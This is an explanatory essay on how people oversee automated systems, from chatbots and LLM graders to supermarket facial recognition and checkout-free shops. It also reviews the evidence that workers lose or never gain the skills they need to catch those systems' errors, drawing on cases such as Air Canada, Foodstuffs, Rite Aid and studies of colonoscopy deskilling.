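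Automated suggestions can still make workers more productive. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that support agents who had them resolved about 15% more problems an hour, but that figure doesn't measure how many wrong suggestions the agents sent to customers.

### Chatbots that hand over some conversations

In the second arrangement, the chatbot answers alone but passes the conversation to a worker in some cases, such as when the customer asks for a person or the software gives its own answer a low confidence score. The worker reads the conversation so far, or a summary of it, while the customer waits. Like a remote assistant for driverless cars, she gets only the cases flagged as difficult. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer with a high confidence score and the customer believes it, the score doesn't trigger a transfer and the customer has no reason to ask for one.

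*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a chatbot error. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought flights to Toronto and back.

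Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee said anything about applying for the fare later. An employee who couldn't see the chat would have had no reason to think the caller needed correcting.

Moffatt first applied for the reduced fare on 17 November 2022. Almost three months later, on 8 February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt had to supply the evidence by sending a screenshot of the chat three days earlier.

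Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada said it would comply. Many customers would have given up on a claim that small, leaving the airline with one less chance to learn of the error.

### Reading conversations afterwards

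In the third arrangement, a reviewer reads the full transcripts of finished conversations, so she can find problems that neither the chatbot nor the customer noticed. She can spend as much time on each conversation as her employer allows, but she misses any error in a conversation she doesn't open.

If a reviewer reads a random 2% of conversations and the chatbot starts to misstate a refund rule, the chance that the reviewer has read none of the first *n* affected conversations is 0.98ⁿ. This falls to 50% after about 34 conversations and to 5% after about 148. Roughly 150 customers could therefore get the wrong answer before the reviewer is 95% likely to have read any of these conversations.

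A language model can grade every conversation instead of a sample, but it may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If both work from an out-of-date copy of the refund policy, the grader will pass the chatbot's wrong answers. They may also make the same mistakes without sharing a document. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of several hundred models. In one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Most of the evidence comes from test questions, so the 60% figure may not apply to service conversations, but the study gives an employer a reason to test a grader before relying on it.

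The natural way to test an automated grader is to have people grade some of the same conversations, but overall agreement between the two sets of grades can be very misleading. Suppose a chatbot answered 950 of 1,000 customers correctly. An automated grader that passed every conversation would agree with an accurate human grader 95% of the time but find none of the 50 errors.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. The formula is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a conversation. In the example, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 95%, so kappa is zero. An employer could also report the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, which is zero here too.

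Human grades can also be wrong. A reviewer who didn't know Air Canada's fare rules would have found the chatbot's incorrect answer polite, complete and relevant.

### Conversations that count as resolved

Companies often judge a chatbot by the share of conversations it "resolves". Its usual weakness as a measure is that it counts every conversation that did not reach a worker as resolved. The invented figures below show what happens if a company counts this way and then hides the button for reaching a person.

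| How the conversation ends | Button easy to find | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gets a correct answer | 600 | 600 |
| Customer believes a wrong answer | 100 | 100 |
| Customer gives up | 150 | 250 |
| Customer reaches a worker | 150 | 50 |
| Company counts as resolved | 850 | 950 |

The resolution rate rises from 85% to 95%, although the chatbot helps nobody new and 100 more customers leave without an answer.

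A satisfaction survey would identify some customers who gave up, if they answered it. It would be less likely to identify those who believed a wrong answer, because they may be pleased until they act on it. Counting customers who return with the same problem is better, provided the company waits long enough and links later phone calls or emails to the original chat. Moffatt came back after six days, but a customer who trusts a wrong answer about a two-year warranty may not return for a year.

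Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published several of these measures in February 2024, a month after launching a chatbot built with OpenAI. It said the chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, were as satisfied as with human agents and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries. The fall in repeat enquiries is the best evidence that the answers were good. Shorter conversations could also mean that the chatbot got the easy questions or that customers left sooner.

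In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. The company began a trial in which it recruited people to answer customers remotely, so that anyone who wanted a person could reach one. Klarna kept its chatbot, which it had estimated was doing the work of 700 agents, and raised that estimate to 853 in November 2025. The 700 was not a count of dismissals, though many headlines presented the trial as Klarna rehiring the staff it had replaced.

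In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing an automated voice system that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and said its assessment had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations".

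Even the bank's figure only weakly supports the cuts. If each call took ten minutes, 2,000 calls would be about 333 hours of work, enough for nine full-time workers. Breaks and time between calls would raise that number, though probably not to 45. The remaining calls may also have been longer than average if the voice system handled the simple ones.

### Facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets

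In shops, a wrong decision can lead staff to confront an innocent customer. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tested facial recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Cameras compared every visitor's face with the store's watchlist of people whom staff had recorded for behaviour such as violence, threats or serious theft.

When the software found a match, two trained staff had to verify it before anyone acted. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the current procedure, in which two people check the match and take no action unless both find the images "reasonably identical".

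The Privacy Commissioner monitored the trial and found that it complied with the country's Privacy Act. The first three figures below come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, and the last two from *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025), a report by the national broadcaster, RNZ.

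| | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat visits | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Confirmed matches | 1,208 |
| People whom staff approached by mistake | 9 |
| People among those nine whom staff asked to leave | 2 |

An average store had 70 alerts in seven months, or one every three days, so staff had time to look carefully. Because 69% of the alerts were confirmed matches, staff also had few false alarms compared with a nurse using the first Epic Sepsis Model. If the other 534 alerts were all false and staff wrongly acted on only nine, the check stopped about 98% of the false alerts. That is far better than the radiologists did in the mammogram experiments. Staff can quickly compare a watchlist picture with a person on camera, and they don't have to repeat the software's work.

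The nine known cases are best read as a minimum, because the stores kept incomplete records. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, cites the full inquiry report. The report estimated that in up to 13 cases, staff approached someone without both checks or realised afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, the notes did not make clear whether the match was right, whether staff approached the person, or both. Sagen treats all 117 as potential failures, but an unclear note is not evidence of a mistake, and many of the 104 matches may have been correct.

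Counts of the mistakes also differed. Foodstuffs North Island first reported one misidentification, plus four cases in which staff established the customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ argued in *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* that all five were misidentifications. The inquiry later found nine.

Nine mistakes in 1,742 alerts is about 0.5%. But staff approached the person after only about half the alerts (RNZ, 2024), so roughly 1% of approaches were to the wrong person. The 1% figure better measures the risk in an approach, since an alert that staff reject does no harm to the shopper.

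The inquiry attributed all nine mistakes to human error, which could cover two kinds of failure. Staff might accept a false match, in which case the software was wrong too, or they might respond to a correct alert by approaching the wrong shopper.

### When two people make the same mistake

A second checker helps most when she judges the match independently. If each checker wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 1%, compared with 10% if the second always agrees with the first. Poor pictures can also mislead both checkers. Sagen reports that the inquiry named low-quality watchlist images as one of four factors in a serious misidentification.

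In the trial's best-known mistake, staff at a New World supermarket in Rotorua wrongly removed a customer, Te-Ani Solomon, in 2024. The people who checked the software's match repeated its error, but accounts differ on who they were. In Te Ao Māori News' *Māori leaders question Bunnings' facial recognition rollout* (2026), the digital expert Karaitiana Taiuru says that people in Australia checked her picture and misidentified her again. The inquiry described a check by two trained staff members.

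Developers overseas built the facial recognition software without training data for New Zealand's population, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner could not be completely confident that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly (*FRT Inquiry*, 2025). The office therefore required human checks to reduce the remaining risk. But if staff struggle to tell apart the same faces as the software does, their checks will be least reliable for the people they are meant to protect. The Commissioner also expected Foodstuffs to monitor whether skin tone affected accuracy and how stores responded.

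One privacy safeguard makes that monitoring harder. At midnight, the system deletes the image behind an alert, and the record it sends head office for auditing doesn't include the picture. An auditor can later see that two people confirmed a match, but can't check the face to judge whether they were right unless other camera footage survives.

Foodstuffs has kept the system but raised the score needed for an alert from 90% to 93%, slightly above the 92.5% the Commissioner recommended. A higher threshold should produce fewer false alerts but miss more people on the watchlist, and staff who see only alerts can't tell how many people are missed. The company's evaluator estimates that serious harmful behaviour fell by 16% during the trial and by 13% over the whole period to July 2026. Sagen considers the 16% estimate unreliable because the comparison stores stopped reporting regularly.

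Bunnings, a hardware chain, followed in April 2026 by introducing facial recognition in two Hamilton stores, also with checks by two staff members. Neerman (2026) reports in *Sainsbury’s sticks with facial recognition despite “false shoplifter” controversy* that the British supermarket chain is continuing to introduce the technology after a store wrongly banned a customer.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, sued the company in December 2023. The FTC alleged that the software had produced thousands of false matches and that employees had followed, searched and expelled customers because of them.

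Rite Aid's employees, like the Foodstuffs staff, received alerts, but theirs came to their phones and carried different instructions. According to the FTC, most watchlist entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Training materials covered false matches briefly or not at all. Later software let employees report a "bad match", and Rite Aid required them to do so but did not enforce the rule.

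Some facial recognition errors would have been obvious to anyone who compared the pictures. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* describes how Rite Aid staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to an image described as showing a white, blonde woman.

Other errors were visible only from head office. In one five-day period, the software matched a single watchlist picture more than 900 times, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. An employee in Seattle saw one plausible alert, but someone who looked at all 900 would have known without examining the faces that nearly all were false, because one person could not have visited so many stores in five days. The regulator alleged that Rite Aid neither tracked false matches nor kept accurate records of what happened after alerts.

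Rite Aid said the allegations concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier. The company settled, so the allegations never went to trial, and the settlement banned it from using the technology for security for five years. It went bankrupt again in 2025 and had closed all its stores by October.

### Shops without checkouts

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers take goods and leave without paying at a till. The system uses cameras and sensors to identify what each person took, and charges them afterwards. In April 2024, news reports said the system relied on more than 1,000 people in India who watched shoppers.

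The reports drew on an earlier investigation by The Information, a technology news site. The investigation, as quoted by Retail Insight Network, reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review in mid-2022, against an internal target of 20 to 50. Whether the system saved any labour would depend on this rate. If each review took three minutes, a shop with 1,000 sales a day would need 35 hours of review a day at the reported rate, but at most two and a half hours at the target.

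Amazon called the reports untrue. In a statement reproduced in Ohio State University's *How does Just Walk Out know what I’m buying?*, it said that nobody watched shoppers live, that staff validated "a small portion of shopping visits" from recorded video, and that people label video to improve the software, as they do for many AI systems. The statement contradicts the claim about live watching but not necessarily the figure of 700, which was for 2022. Amazon did not say how small the portion was. In January 2026, it announced that it would close its Go and Fresh shops, but continued to sell the system to other businesses.

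A reviewer can replay recorded video of a customer reaching for a shelf and correct the bill before or after the customer sees it. However, she will miss errors in any sale the system did not select for review. Customers can catch some of these errors on their receipts, but they are more likely to complain about being charged for a sandwich they didn't take than about getting one for free. Complaints alone would therefore overstate how often the system overcharges relative to how often it undercharges.

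## Do people lose, or never gain, the skill they need to oversee?

Bainbridge argued that automation deprives overseers of the practice they need to maintain their skill. The direct evidence is thin and conflicting. Experienced doctors in Poland found fewer growths without detection software after they had started using it, but later studies in Norway and Japan found no decline. Customer-support agents who had learned from an AI tool kept some of their gains during outages. Beginners may be at greater risk, although the best-known studies of beginners are of robotic surgery and programming, not oversight jobs.

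### Three meanings of deskilling

People use the word "deskilling" for three claims. The first is that a practised ability fades when a system takes over the task. The second is that newcomers never acquire the ability because the system did the task from their first day. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, call this "never-skilling" and consider it a greater long-term threat to medical education than the loss of existing skills. The third is that employers redesign jobs so that they need less skill.

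A contact centre agent who judged refund claims for ten years and now approves a chatbot's drafts may become worse at judging claims herself. A colleague who joined last month may never learn to judge them. The company may also stop hiring people who can investigate a claim and instead hire people to click through drafts for lower pay, which changes the job even if nobody's ability has changed.

Skill loss, failure to learn and job redesign each require different evidence. Researchers need to compare people's unaided performance with their own earlier unaided performance to find out whether skill fades. They can find out whether newcomers fail to learn only by comparing people who trained with the system to people who trained without it. Evidence of job redesign comes from changes in training time, pay and job descriptions.

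The redesign claim goes back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman argued that managers give the planning of work to a few specialists and leave everyone else with simple steps that cheaper, more replaceable workers can carry out. ProPublica's account of Cigna, which the company disputes, fits this description, since doctors reportedly needed a licence to do the job but had no time to use their medical judgement.

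Shoshana Zuboff argued in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) that computers can also "informate" work, meaning that they produce new information about a process. She studied paper mills where operators who had judged the pulp by sight and touch moved to control rooms full of data. They could understand the whole plant better than before if managers trained them to interpret the data and let them act on it. Managers face the same choice with oversight. A transcript reviewer who sees which questions a chatbot most often gets wrong knows something that no single agent used to know, but she can use it only if her job allows her to.

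Redesign can also cause the other two kinds of deskilling. Once a job no longer includes a task, experienced workers stop practising it and new ones have no opportunity to learn it.

### Experienced endoscopists in Poland

The most direct evidence that skill fades comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

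Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software was on some days and off others. This let the researchers compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before the software was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

Before the introduction, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69), which would reduce a 28.4% chance of detection to about 21.5%.

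The endoscopists did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths after AI was introduced. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest loss, but most of the missed adenomas were probably less advanced. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique explains that cancers and large growths are easier to see than small ones.

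### What else could explain the Polish result

The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with the software on. Patients who had unaided colonoscopies in the later period were slightly younger, which would reduce detection, but more of them were men, which would increase it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. However, the researchers did not know why 37% of patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for differences in the reasons.

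The results from days with the software on are also hard to interpret. On those days, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier, although such software usually raises detection. Detection fell whether the software was on or off, but was a little higher with it on. This could have happened because adenomas were less common among the later patients, or because the endoscopists had lost skill and the software made up for only part of the loss.

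Budzyń and colleagues favour the second reading. They add that in many trials of detection software, the same doctors work with and without it, and that these trials exaggerate the software's benefit if using it makes the doctors worse on the days without it.

Season is a weaker explanation. The first period fell mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter, but adenomas take years to grow, so season could affect the result only through who attends or how the staff work.

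Reduced effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers had no record of withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument back, and doctors who withdraw it faster usually find less. The study therefore can't distinguish endoscopists who had become worse at recognising adenomas from those who had become less thorough.

The doctors seem more likely to have changed their habits than to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They had decades of experience, and during the three months with the software they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. Patients would be worse off either way, but a doctor can regain her concentration faster than a lost skill.

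The drop was also uneven. The results for each centre, some of which follow from the published totals, were:

| Centre | Adenomas found in, before | Adenomas found in, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% of patients | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Siddique concludes that the best performers slipped most. Budzyń and colleagues point to regression to the mean as another possibility. A centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period probably had some luck, so its rate will tend to fall in the next period whatever the doctors do. This could explain why the drop was largest at Centre 3, but it less easily explains the overall drop, because the centres with low rates should then have improved, and they did not.

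A few doctors account for much of the result. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women performed only about a quarter of the colonoscopies but contributed roughly two-thirds of the overall drop. Nothing in the study suggests why software would affect women more. With so few doctors, something particular to one or two of them or to their centre could have produced the difference.

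### Norway and Japan

Sánchez calls the Polish result a "signal", meaning it comes from a single study or a design open to other explanations. Two other studies of experienced endoscopists did not find the same decline.

The Norwegian trial differs more in design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or larger.

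| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group performed clearly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

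The trial makes a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Their odds ratio, not adjusted for differences between patients, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the low end of that interval, their detection rate would have dropped from 28.3% to about 23%. The software had not improved their results while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm, and the growths the Polish doctors missed may have been small.

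The less experienced doctors reached the last phase almost two years after the study began, on average, and could have improved through ordinary practice in the meantime. That improvement could hide some loss of skill from using the software. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that unaided performance may drop while people are still using a system and recover once they stop. This could explain why their result differs from the Polish one, since the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the software, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

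Results from a Japanese hospital make this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years as they worked both in endoscopy rooms with detection software and in the half without it. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without the software did not decline, and doctors who had high detection rates at the start improved. Like the Polish doctors, they alternated between working with and without the software, but they did so for much longer, which also gave them more time to improve for other reasons.

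A stable detection rate does not guarantee that doctors are finding the same kinds of growth. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that the Japanese doctors had found more invasive cancers in the rooms without software, and suggested that the software's marks draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team gave the counts as 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it. It argued that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large to overlook easily, and that the two groups of patients had probably differed in some unmeasured way. The dispute is about what doctors find with the software, not their unaided skill, but a detection rate that counts every adenoma equally can't settle either question.

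### Radiotherapy, accounting and flying

Evidence from other work is less direct, and much of it is self-reported. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 people at a North American hospital system that had introduced software for planning radiotherapy. The software drafts a plan for how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and specialists review and adjust it. Planning became 15% faster, and the specialists said they felt more confident.

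After a few months, some of the specialists expressed doubts. One said "My intuition is rusting", and another admitted to accepting the software's suggestions without knowing the reasons for them. Ehsan and colleagues call this "intuition rust" and argue that ordinary performance figures don't show it, because speed and plan quality can improve while the specialists' own judgement weakens.

These remarks are good evidence that specialists were approving plans they did not understand, which is a problem for oversight whether or not they had lost any skill. They are weaker evidence that skill was lost, since people can overestimate or underestimate their own abilities. Many participants had also feared from the start that AI would sideline or replace them. Testing their unaided planning before and after the year would have been more informative, although such a test would be hard to score because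 several plans can be acceptable for the same patient.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US healthcare workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skill. These figures measure opinion and would probably rise after news coverage of the Polish study even if nobody's skill had changed.

Lenharo describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than ten years. When their firm stopped using it, they turned out to have forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a single case without a control group, but forgetting is a more natural explanation here than in Poland, because the accountants had gone a decade without practice, while the Polish doctors had gone only a few days at a time.

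The accountants seem not to have noticed the problem until the system was gone. While they had it, their figures came out as usual, so their ability to produce or check those figures alone went untested.

Flying offers a better test of which skills last, because researchers can switch off the automation in a simulator. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots performed routine and unusual tasks in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

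Most oversight is more like recognising a failed instrument than handling the controls. If overseers' skills follow the same pattern as the pilots', the skill they need most fades sooner. But 16 pilots is a small sample, and without a test from earlier in their careers, nobody can tell how much skill they had lost.

The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. They may have lost the skill because they had stopped following the flight, or they may have been less attentive pilots to begin with. If the first explanation is right, overseers can preserve some skill by following the system's work closely, even without doing it themselves.

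### Support agents when the tool was down

The strongest evidence against simple dependence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave agents a tool that suggested replies during chats. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

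Agents using the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, but the gain varied widely. New and less skilled agents improved most. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work dropped slightly.

The tool sometimes failed, leaving agents without suggestions. During these failures, agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. The effect was larger among those who had followed its suggestions more closely, which suggests that they had learned from them rather than merely passing them on.

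The tool's design may explain why. It was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so its suggested replies showed newcomers what a good agent might say. Newcomers had to read each suggestion before sending it, and they saw similar ones many times. By contrast, a mark on an endoscopist's screen shows where to look in one image but doesn't explain why the spot is suspicious. No study has compared the two forms of help in the same job, so this explanation is still a guess.

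The finding is limited as evidence about oversight. Handling a chat quickly is different from spotting a wrong suggestion, and an agent could have learned the tool's mistakes along with its good answers. The failures were also short, so they showed only what agents remembered while still using the tool regularly, not what they would remember after a year without it. The small drop in quality among the best agents matters because a company would probably choose them to check the tool's work.

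### Beginners who get less practice

A system can stop newcomers from learning even if it makes no decisions. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) compares open and robotic surgery, based on observation and interviews at US teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so a trainee takes part and gradually does more. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control all the instruments from a console, so the trainee often has little to do but watch.

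Most trainees in robotic surgery therefore got little useful practice. A minority became competent through methods such as specialising early, rehearsing with simulators and videos, and operating with less supervision than the rules intended. Their success shows that trainees could still learn, but only if they were willing to depart from the normal training route. Hospitals kept granting qualifications to trainees who had barely operated.

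The robot in Beane's study carries out the surgeon's movements and makes no decisions, so his finding applies to automated decisions only where a system removes practice in the same way. That is plausible in a contact centre where a chatbot answers all the simple questions. New agents used to learn on those questions, but now they start with the difficult ones that the chatbot passes on.

In a 2026 randomised trial described by Lenharo, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task meant to teach them something new. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others.

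The engineers who had the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. They would need this skill to oversee the assistant's work, but they had not acquired it while producing code themselves. An employer who looked only at the finished code would not have noticed that they lacked it.

The trial tested people soon after one short software task, so its results may not hold for an apprentice in a clinic or warehouse who meets the same kind of case every day for months. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin report that participants who stayed mentally engaged while using the assistant, for example by asking for explanations, still learned. But these participants chose to work that way, so they may already have been keener learners.

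In medicine, most studies of beginners measure how well they perform with the software on. Oettl and colleagues cite evidence that trainee radiologists made fewer errors and agreed with each other more when they used software to score lung disease on X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that these doctors detected more adenomas with software. Neither finding shows what beginners can do without help, so the colonoscopy paper lists their unaided performance after training as the priority for future research.

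The little evidence on that question is favourable. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists who had trained with and without software. Those trained with it did better on measures of quality. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

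### When a lost skill does no harm

Some skills can be lost without harm. Oettl and colleagues compare AI in medicine to the calculator, which they say freed mathematicians for harder problems without making them less capable. They expect doctors to move similarly from routine tasks to complex reasoning, contact with patients and supervision of AI systems. In their view, a doctor who has to confirm or override each suggestion is still practising the skill, so deskilling will become a real concern only when systems carry out whole tasks alone.

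In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. Better technology had reduced the need for the old skill as a backup.

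This argument is persuasive for skills that people used only to do the task. Nobody needs to sort parcels from memory if scanners read the labels reliably and any worker can read an address when a scanner fails. Preserving the old skill would take up training time that the warehouse could put to better use.

It is less persuasive for oversight, because an overseer often needs the old skill to judge the system's work. Confirming a suggestion is practice only if she thinks about the case, and the experiments on wrong advice show that people often follow the system instead. Whether a loss matters depends on what else could reveal an error:

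| Skill that the overseer loses | What could still reveal an error | Is the loss harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a customer's refund by hand | A separate program can repeat the sum | No |
| Remembering the fare rules | She can look them up, if she has time | Only when she is rushed |
| Planning a delivery route | Late deliveries show that the routes are poor | Probably not, if lateness is cheap |
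| Recognising a flat growth in the bowel | Nothing, until the patient falls ill | Yes |

The calculator belongs in the top row because it is almost never wrong, and a rough estimate or a second calculator will expose most typing mistakes. By contrast, the first Epic Sepsis Model missed two in three patients with sepsis, and a nurse who could no longer recognise sepsis would have had no warning of those cases.

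An organisation does not need every worker to keep a skill. In the years Chehade describes, a hospital could manage with a few surgeons who knew how to open the abdomen, as long as one could arrive in time. Similarly, a robotaxi company can send someone to a car that has stopped. These arrangements work because the failure is obvious enough that someone knows to call for help. If software leaves a growth unmarked and the endoscopist misses it too, nobody knows that an expert is needed.

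New skills can replace some of the old ones. An overseer can learn which kinds of case her system handles badly and check those more closely, as some doctors do with AI-drafted notes. To learn this, she has to find out when the system was wrong. The radiologists in the MASAI trial could find out from the test results of the women they recalled. Without such results, an overseer has to recognise the errors herself, which requires the skill the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

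Keeping an old skill may not be enough either. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that medicine is regrouping patients by molecular features and predicted risk, so a doctor who recognises the traditional diseases as well as ever can still be unable to judge a recommendation based on the new groups. Similarly, a claims reviewer who knows an insurer's old policy perfectly could be unable to tell whether the system is right after the insurer introduces a new policy.

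## How can an employer tell whether staff could still work without the system?

The surest way is to switch the system off and test staff on cases with known answers. Results from ordinary work can't show whether staff could manage without the system, because they measure the staff and the system together.

Gan and Gan explain what to test and how much skill to keep. Their mathematical model treats people's ability to find errors as a stock that shrinks over time and that practice and training replenish. It covers software that helps staff find a particular kind of error, such as the software that marks growths for an endoscopist. They also provide a method of measurement, but report no test of workers.

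### Measuring skill with d′

The share of errors a reviewer catches is a poor measure of skill by itself, because she could catch every error by flagging every case. The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, combines the share of errors she catches and the share of correct decisions she wrongly flags into one number.

Suppose each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, and she flags every case above some cut-off. Her impressions of correct cases form a bell curve. Her impressions of wrong cases form another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. If it is zero, she can't tell wrong cases from correct ones. The formula is:

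d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. If the reviewer may flag only 5% of correct cases, her cut-off must be 1.645 standard deviations above the average for correct cases. She will catch half of the errors if their average is at the cut-off, which gives a d′ of 1.645. She will catch 90% if their average is about 1.28 standard deviations above the cut-off, which gives a d′ of 2.926.

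Two reviewers with the same d′ can have very different hit rates. With a d′ of 1.645, a reviewer who flags 5% of correct cases catches 50% of errors, and one who flags 20% catches 79%. A manager who looked only at hit rates would think the second reviewer was more skilled, when she is only more willing to flag cases.

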